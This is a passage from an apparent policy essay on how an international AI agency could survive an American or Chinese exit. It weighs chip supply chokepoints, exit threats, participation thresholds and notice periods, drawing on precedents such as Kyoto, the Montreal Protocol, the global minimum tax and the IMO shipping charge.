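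Taiwan could act fastest. As of January 2026, 94 per cent of the graphics processors the United States imported came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an American consultancy. But the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs American equipment and design software for its factories. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that TSMC's dependence on equipment from America and its allies puts it within the US sphere of influence.

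American law lets the United States use that dependence to restrict foreign companies' sales. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that companies in other countries make with American technology, as Law in Action explains. Washington extended the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. After an American exit, Washington could use the rule to bar TSMC from supplying AI chips to the agency's members.

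The rule can block a sale but cannot compel one. If Taiwan refused to supply the United States and Washington refused to let TSMC supply anyone else, nobody would get new chips. The United States would keep its 72 per cent share of compute, so it could wait longer than the states trying to bring it back.

A stoppage would also do wider economic damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its researcher Daniel Carey used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace how a shock in Taiwan or a break in trade would spread. The estimate covers whole economies, so it is little help in judging who would suffer most in AI, since the American AI industry relies on Taiwan far more than the American economy as a whole does.

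Insurance Journal (2026) published projections that a war over Taiwan would, in its first year, reduce GDP by 23 per cent in South Korea, 14.7 per cent in Japan, 11 per cent in China, 10.9 per cent in the European Union and 6.6 per cent in the United States. A war would cause much more destruction than an export ban, but the order of the losses also suggests that the states enforcing a ban could lose more than the state they were trying to punish.

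These states also rely on the United States for defence, which makes an embargo even less likely. The United States has tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea and is Taiwan's main arms supplier. Taiwanese leaders speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will help defend the island because it needs Taiwanese chips. Cutting off the supply would remove that reason, so Taiwan would be risking its survival to enforce an AI treaty. The Stimson Center found that American pressure to move chip production to Arizona has already weakened Taiwanese trust in the United States. As production moves, Taiwan will lose some of its leverage over Washington and some of its assurance of American protection.

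No American ally seems to have used a chip chokepoint against Washington. Europeans have discussed ASML as a possible source of leverage, but that falls well short of a government threat. The closest precedent is a dispute between two American allies. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korean companies bought heavily from Japanese suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing, partly because Japan continued to grant licences and partly because they found other sources. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The dispute was a mild test of such leverage, but it gave South Korea a lasting reason to buy elsewhere.

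China, in contrast, has used its minerals against the United States and obtained a concession, so it would be the chokepoint state best able to punish an American exit. But other members would trust its enforcement least, since they could not tell whether Beijing was defending the agency or pursuing its own trade dispute. Cutting off minerals could also easily hurt Taiwanese, Japanese and Dutch companies.

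### The Secure Chips Agreement without the United States

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency's members a standing rule for denying chips to states that reject its safeguards, so they would not have to organise an embargo from scratch. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity. Members would then track who held the chips and audit a random sample. Features built into the chips would come later, and the agreement would support the agency's own monitoring only in the last phase.

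The plan builds on existing export controls, many of them American. The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing laws, which they tightened in 2023 at Washington's request. They could legally apply those laws to other destinations, but they would need a new political decision to use them against the United States.

Taiwan presents a different difficulty because it is not a UN member and China opposes its participation in most international bodies. The agency might depend on a government that had no vote in it. Taiwan's membership in the WTO as a separate customs territory offers a precedent for solving this, but China would have to accept a similar arrangement.

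Features built into chips, such as the location tracking Belfield mentions, could extend the agreement to hardware that companies had already installed. A chip that reported its position would help to find smuggled hardware, but it would not stop a known data centre in Texas from training a model. American companies design most of the chips, so the US government could also tell them to leave such features out or switch them off.

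After an American exit, the agreement's records would be more useful than its power to deny chips. Farrell and Newman call this use of information from a network's hubs the panopticon effect. TSMC knows how many processors it packages, the Korean companies know how much memory they sell, and customs offices record where the goods go. Epoch AI can already estimate national shares of compute from public trade data. With confidential records from suppliers, the agency could keep a much better running count of the chips entering the United States and notice a sudden build-up.

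The US government might press the suppliers to withhold the records, but sharing them would be far less provocative than stopping shipments. A chip count based on the records would not show how the chips were being used, and it would miss some of those made and packaged in America. The agency would regain some of its knowledge of American capacity, but not its control.

### The San Francisco Declaration

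In late 2026 the states that control the chip supply chain were organising with the United States. On 15 November the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom) signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed an earlier Financial Times list of nine governments, including the United States but not Singapore.

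The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Its signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and on protecting both from theft, disruption and hostile control. They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience. None of the groups has the job of limiting frontier AI or inspecting the companies that train it.

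The declaration was aimed mainly at China. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described it as a message to Beijing before that week's meeting between Trump and Xi. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

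Taiwan and the Netherlands, the two most important chokepoint states, were not among the ten. Taiwan had endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in January. The Netherlands had joined the wider initiative and was due to sign the new declaration a week later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). On 25 November the Chinese newspaper still counted nine partners.

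The declaration's commitments are loose, and it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the whole initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

Even so, it could become useful after a Chinese exit. The members would already have a shared list of technologies to protect and officials used to working together on supply chains, and tighter controls on China would fit its purpose. After an American exit, it would work against the agency because the United States convenes the coalition. Japan and South Korea would have to choose between staying in the coalition that protects their supply chains and joining an embargo against the United States.

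## The threat of leaving, and treaty terms meant to limit it

A leading state can weaken an AI agency without leaving it. The other members know roughly how much they would lose if it left, so a credible threat to leave may be enough to make them soften the rules. Treaty drafters try to limit such threats with participation thresholds, notice periods and restrictions on trade with non-members. These terms can bring in hesitant states, but they have worked much less well when the United States objected. It obtained an exemption from the global minimum tax, and its opposition has held up a carbon price on shipping since 2025.

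### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Voice carries more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, the organisation may lose the members who would have pushed hardest for improvement. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because dissatisfied customers sent their goods by lorry instead.

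In an AI agency, the United States would have by far the strongest voice. For a rough estimate, suppose the other members value the agency at

*V* = *q* × *C*,

where *q* is the strictness of the rules, from 0 to 1, and *C* is coverage. An agency with the strictest rules but without the United States is worth 0.28. With every state inside, it is worth *q*. The others therefore do better by keeping the United States as long as the rules retain more than 28 per cent of their strictness, so Washington could bargain away up to 72 per cent of it. Beijing could bargain away only 10 per cent. The same calculation for WHO, using population, gives the United States 4 per cent, or about 18 per cent if its exit also cuts the value of WHO's work by 15 per cent through the lost money.

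The formula understates China's power over limits on training. Those limits would probably fail within months of a Chinese exit, so members who wanted them would have to make large concessions to either leading state.

A threat to leave also has to be believable, so the government making it must prefer leaving to accepting the rules on offer. An American threat would have been easy to believe in late 2026, when President Trump was already refusing joint limits because the United States was ahead. A powerful member may not need to threaten to leave. Duck of Minerva's *Decoding "America First"* argues that a dissatisfied state with enough influence inside a body usually just criticizes it publicly, because the other members are likely to give way.

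### The record of threats and withdrawals

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. This is only three or four a year, and they found no recent increase. Governments usually withdraw, or threaten to, because they have tried and failed to change the organisation from within. States are more likely to leave if their preferences have moved away from those of other members. States that are losing power are also more likely to leave, because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later.

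Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that about 90 per cent of threats to leave international organizations are not carried out, though Vabulas gave a figure of 80 per cent in an interview with Khan, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*. Neither figure measures how often threats succeed, since a state may drop a threat because it got what it wanted, because its government changed or because it was bluffing.

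A threat to leave succeeded most clearly at the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave. It complained that outdated classifications favoured Chinese shippers, as ECFR's *Multilateralism with less America* recounts. In September 2019 the members agreed to let the United States set its own rates from the following July, and it withdrew its notice.

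Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO is weaker evidence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that allies then sped up their plans to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. But they had made that commitment in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, so they had another strong reason to spend more.

Organisations usually survive even when a powerful member leaves. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), by the same researchers, compares how long organisations lasted with and without withdrawals. Of 51 that lost an economically powerful member, only five died. None of the 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, and it rejoined six of them. Losing a powerful member was associated with longer survival, possibly because the remaining members reformed the body or worked together more easily. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a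 study of regional organisations, finds that the changes that follow threats and exits often strengthen the institution.

These results are less reassuring for an AI agency than they seem. An organisation counts as alive if it keeps at least three members and a secretariat and still holds meetings, even if it governs very little. Losing a founding member did raise the risk of death, and the United States would probably be a founder. Three of the five organisations that died dealt with commodities, where one state's output can matter as much as its dues. Australia produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, which collapsed within a few years. The United States has more than 60 per cent of the world's compute.

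About half of the states that withdraw eventually return, but not always soon. The United States announced its first exit from UNESCO in 1983 and came back in 2003. An AI agency could hardly wait that long, because the leading developers are only months ahead of their nearest rivals.

Most exits do not set off others, but the departure of a powerful state makes further exits more likely. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. Germany and Britain stayed at the time because of the reforms that followed, so the members' response can delay further exits. Britain later left, and eight other countries followed it out between 2012 and 2017.

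Leaving damages a state's reputation. Investors see more political risk in it, and other governments become less likely to sign treaties with it. But the 2025 book *Exit from International Organizations* finds that the material losses are limited on average, at least for economic organisations. One reason is that governments tend to leave when they expect to lose little. A treaty that relied on reputation alone would therefore do little to keep a state from leaving if it expected a large gain.

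### Participation thresholds

A participation threshold keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. It protects the first members from accepting burdens that their competitors avoid, but it can also give a state the power to block the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including ones from industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had 36.1 per cent, rejected the treaty in 2001. This gave Russia, with 17.4 per cent, a veto, because the remaining industrialised countries had only 46.5 per cent. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, narrowly missed having a veto, because the total could still reach 55.4 per cent without Japan and the United States.

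Russia used its position to win concessions. Later in 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Putin said this would help ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. Russia gave up almost nothing by joining, because its target required no cuts. Its emissions had already fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed.

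An AI treaty could set a similar threshold in compute. About 72 per cent of compute is in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere.

| Share of world compute required | Members needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 18% | Neither leading state, if enough others join |
| Above 18%, up to 28% | The United States or China |
| Above 28%, up to 72% | The United States, which could meet the threshold alone |
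| Above 72%, up to 90% | The United States and others, not necessarily China |
| Above 90% | The United States, China and others |

If the threshold for entry into force were above 28 per cent, the treaty could not take effect without the United States. Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold would give the United States a stronger position than Russia ever had, because no combination of other states could bring the treaty into force. A 25 per cent threshold could be met without the United States, but China would then have the veto that Russia had over Kyoto, since the remaining states have only 18 per cent.

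The baseline date also matters. Kyoto's 1990 baseline gave Russia credit for factories that had since closed. An AI treaty based on 2025 compute would soon understate the American share, which at recent rates of growth would reach 77 per cent after two years. Any threshold above 23 per cent, if based on up-to-date figures, would then be impossible to meet without the United States.

The agency could reduce this problem by giving each task its own threshold. Research assessment and incident reporting are useful even with few members, so they could begin at 15 per cent. Limits on training could wait until members had more than 90 per cent. Each leading state would then have a veto over the limits, but the other states would lose little, because the limits would not last without both leaders.

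Kyoto's threshold applied only to the treaty's start, and the treaty stayed in force when Canada left in 2012. But an AI agency could suspend its limits whenever coverage fell below the threshold. This would remove part of the reward for leaving first, because a state that left could no longer count on the others holding back while it advanced. But the rule would also strengthen the threat of leaving, since a single leading state could suspend the limits for everyone by giving notice.

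### Notice periods

A state that leaves the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained.

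A lot can change in AI in three months. If the world's compute triples in a year, it grows by almost a third in a quarter, and Roodman and Bye's figures imply that the price of a given level of performance falls by nearly half. In that time, the chips in the United States at the end of 2025 could perform around 2,200 times as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The agency's rules would still apply during the notice period, and its inspectors could stay. But a company in the departing state could buy chips, prepare data and plan a large training run without breaking any limit, then start the run on the day the notice expired. The other members could do much less to prepare, because most of them need more than two years to build a data centre. A short notice period therefore helps the departing state more than the remaining members.

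A notice period is useful mainly because it gives states time to talk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that most organisations require six months to a year, and advise the remaining members not to treat an announcement as final. The postal dispute ended within its notice period, as did the first American attempt to leave WHO. Trump gave a year's notice in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it in January 2021.

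A longer notice period makes such a reversal more likely. If an American president were equally likely to give notice at any point in a four-year term, a three-month period would run past the next inauguration one time in 16, and a 12-month period one time in four. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, which also gives the other members time to prepare. But a government that expected to gain a decisive lead might not wait, and North Korea's behaviour suggests that a notice clause can do little to prevent that.

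### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave governments a material reason to join. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals, mainly CFCs, from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to restrict imports from non-parties of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's controls.

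These rules put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country *c*, and full access to the world market for the affected goods is worth *b*. If members make up a share *m* of that market, the country gains by joining once *b* × *m* is greater than *c*. Each new member raises *m*, which may lead another country to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, though trade limits were only part of the reason. From 1990, a fund also paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals.

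The United States had also been among the treaty's main supporters. It had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986. The treaty needed ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The big consumers could have used this threshold to delay the treaty, as Russia could under Kyoto, but chose not to because they wanted the treaty.

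The closest proposal for AI is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Its International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate their AI companies to a common minimum standard. National regulators would deal directly with the companies, so a state with leading developers would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors might steal their secrets. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips.

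In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these trade limits into its own law to be certified. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Here enforcement would happen by default, and a government could avoid it only by changing its law and risking its own certification. Trager and colleagues say such requirements have worked well in the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

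They also acknowledge that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that would turn the strong version into the weak one, "if it survived at all". The Montreal calculation explains why. After an American exit, each remaining member would have to choose between trade with the other members and trade with the United States. Canada and Mexico, which sell most of their exports to the United States, would probably leave first. Each departure would make the certified market smaller and the next departure more likely. Trade limits pull countries towards the larger market, which for AI goods could easily be the American one.

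The import rule would also become harder to apply as AI spread. If American firms used uncertified AI to write software, design cars and run call centres, a strict reading would bar most American exports. Few governments would enforce that. The chip rule would be narrower, but it would face the same obstacles that make allied suppliers unlikely to attempt chip cut-offs.

### The global minimum tax

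The global minimum tax had a term much like the one Trager and colleagues propose. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate.

Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside some deductions, it owes another $10 million. The country where it earned the profit can collect that sum first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the company's home country can. If neither does, a backstop lets other countries where the company has staff and property divide the sum among themselves. A government that stayed outside would give up the revenue without protecting its companies from the tax.

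The United States never adopted the rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. A bill in Congress would have raised taxes on investors from countries that used the backstop, by up to 20 percentage points in one version. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the measure. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption.

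American groups no longer face the backstop or the rule that lets a parent company's home country collect, but they still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where their subsidiaries earn profits. Those taxes are bringing in money. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives instead. In November, tax specialists were still debating whether the scheme had survived the American exemption, a question Baker (2026) covers in the podcast *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires*.

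The American objection therefore removed the backstop for companies from the United States, the country it most needed to cover, but left each country free to tax profits earned on its own territory. Governments have a reason to keep collecting those taxes whatever the United States does, because they keep the revenue.

### The carbon price on shipping

The shipping case went worse. In April 2025 members of the IMO approved a Net-Zero Framework, which set two targets for how much greenhouse gas a large ship's fuel could produce per unit of energy. Ships that missed them would pay $100 or $380 into a fund for each tonne of excess emissions. The framework still needed formal adoption, by a two-thirds majority if it came to a vote.

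Before that vote, in October 2025, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Governments adjourned the session for a year by 57 votes to 49. The United States' power came from its markets and ports. It didn't threaten to leave the IMO, and it registers only around 1 per cent of the world's merchant shipping. A state can therefore block an agreement even if it does hardly any of the activity the agreement would govern.

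Countries inspect ships in their ports under IMO rules whatever flag the ships fly, so American goods would still have travelled on ships that paid the charge even if the United States had refused to join. These inspections make shipping rules hard to escape, but they also gave the United States a reason to stop the framework before it became law. An AI agency with harsh terms for states that do not join could provoke the same response from a leading state during negotiations.

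The IMO's Net-Zero Framework seemed to be recovering in 2026. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported in September that it had come through another round of talks largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. Then a working group ended without an agreed text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), several delegations in the group argued that the treaty the framework would amend does not allow mandatory payments.

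By 3 December governments were reopening key provisions (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). They approved but did not adopt a compromise text that weakens the earlier measures (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). The session closed on 4 December with no deal on a carbon price.

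MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that pricing can no longer begin before 2029 and that 2030 is the first possible year of compliance. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme that would also count liquefied natural gas as an alternative fuel. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still support the core design, including the two targets and the fund. Talks will continue in 2027.

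### When such terms hold

Much of the difference between these cases comes from whether the most powerful state, the United States, supported the measure. Montreal's trade limits had American support and worked. The tax backstop and the shipping charge would have imposed costs on American companies or trade. Washington had rejected those costs, and it could retaliate in areas unrelated to either agreement.

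The United States opposed both measures, but the minimum tax partly survived because dozens of countries had already put it into national law, and undoing it would have taken many separate decisions. The IMO's shipping charge stalled because it still needed one collective vote, which the United States only had to delay. A government could also collect a domestic top-up tax without anyone else's help and keep the money, while no state could bring the shipping charge into force alone.

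An AI agency could copy the part of the tax that lasted. Members could write testing and reporting rules into national law from the start and apply them to any model sold or data centre built on their territory. Enforcing the rules would give each member its own safety information, and none would have to punish the United States. Such rules could outlast an American exit, though they would not limit training in the United States. They would also be less vulnerable to a threat to leave than rules that members had to vote on again every year.

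The harsher terms fit a Chinese exit better. If the United States remained a member, certification would start from conditions close to Montreal's, because members would have most of the market and design nearly all the best chips. China could still retaliate by restricting mineral exports, as it did in 2025, so members would need stockpiles or other suppliers before relying on trade limits. They would also have to give China legal access to advanced chips while it remained a member, or China would lose little by leaving.
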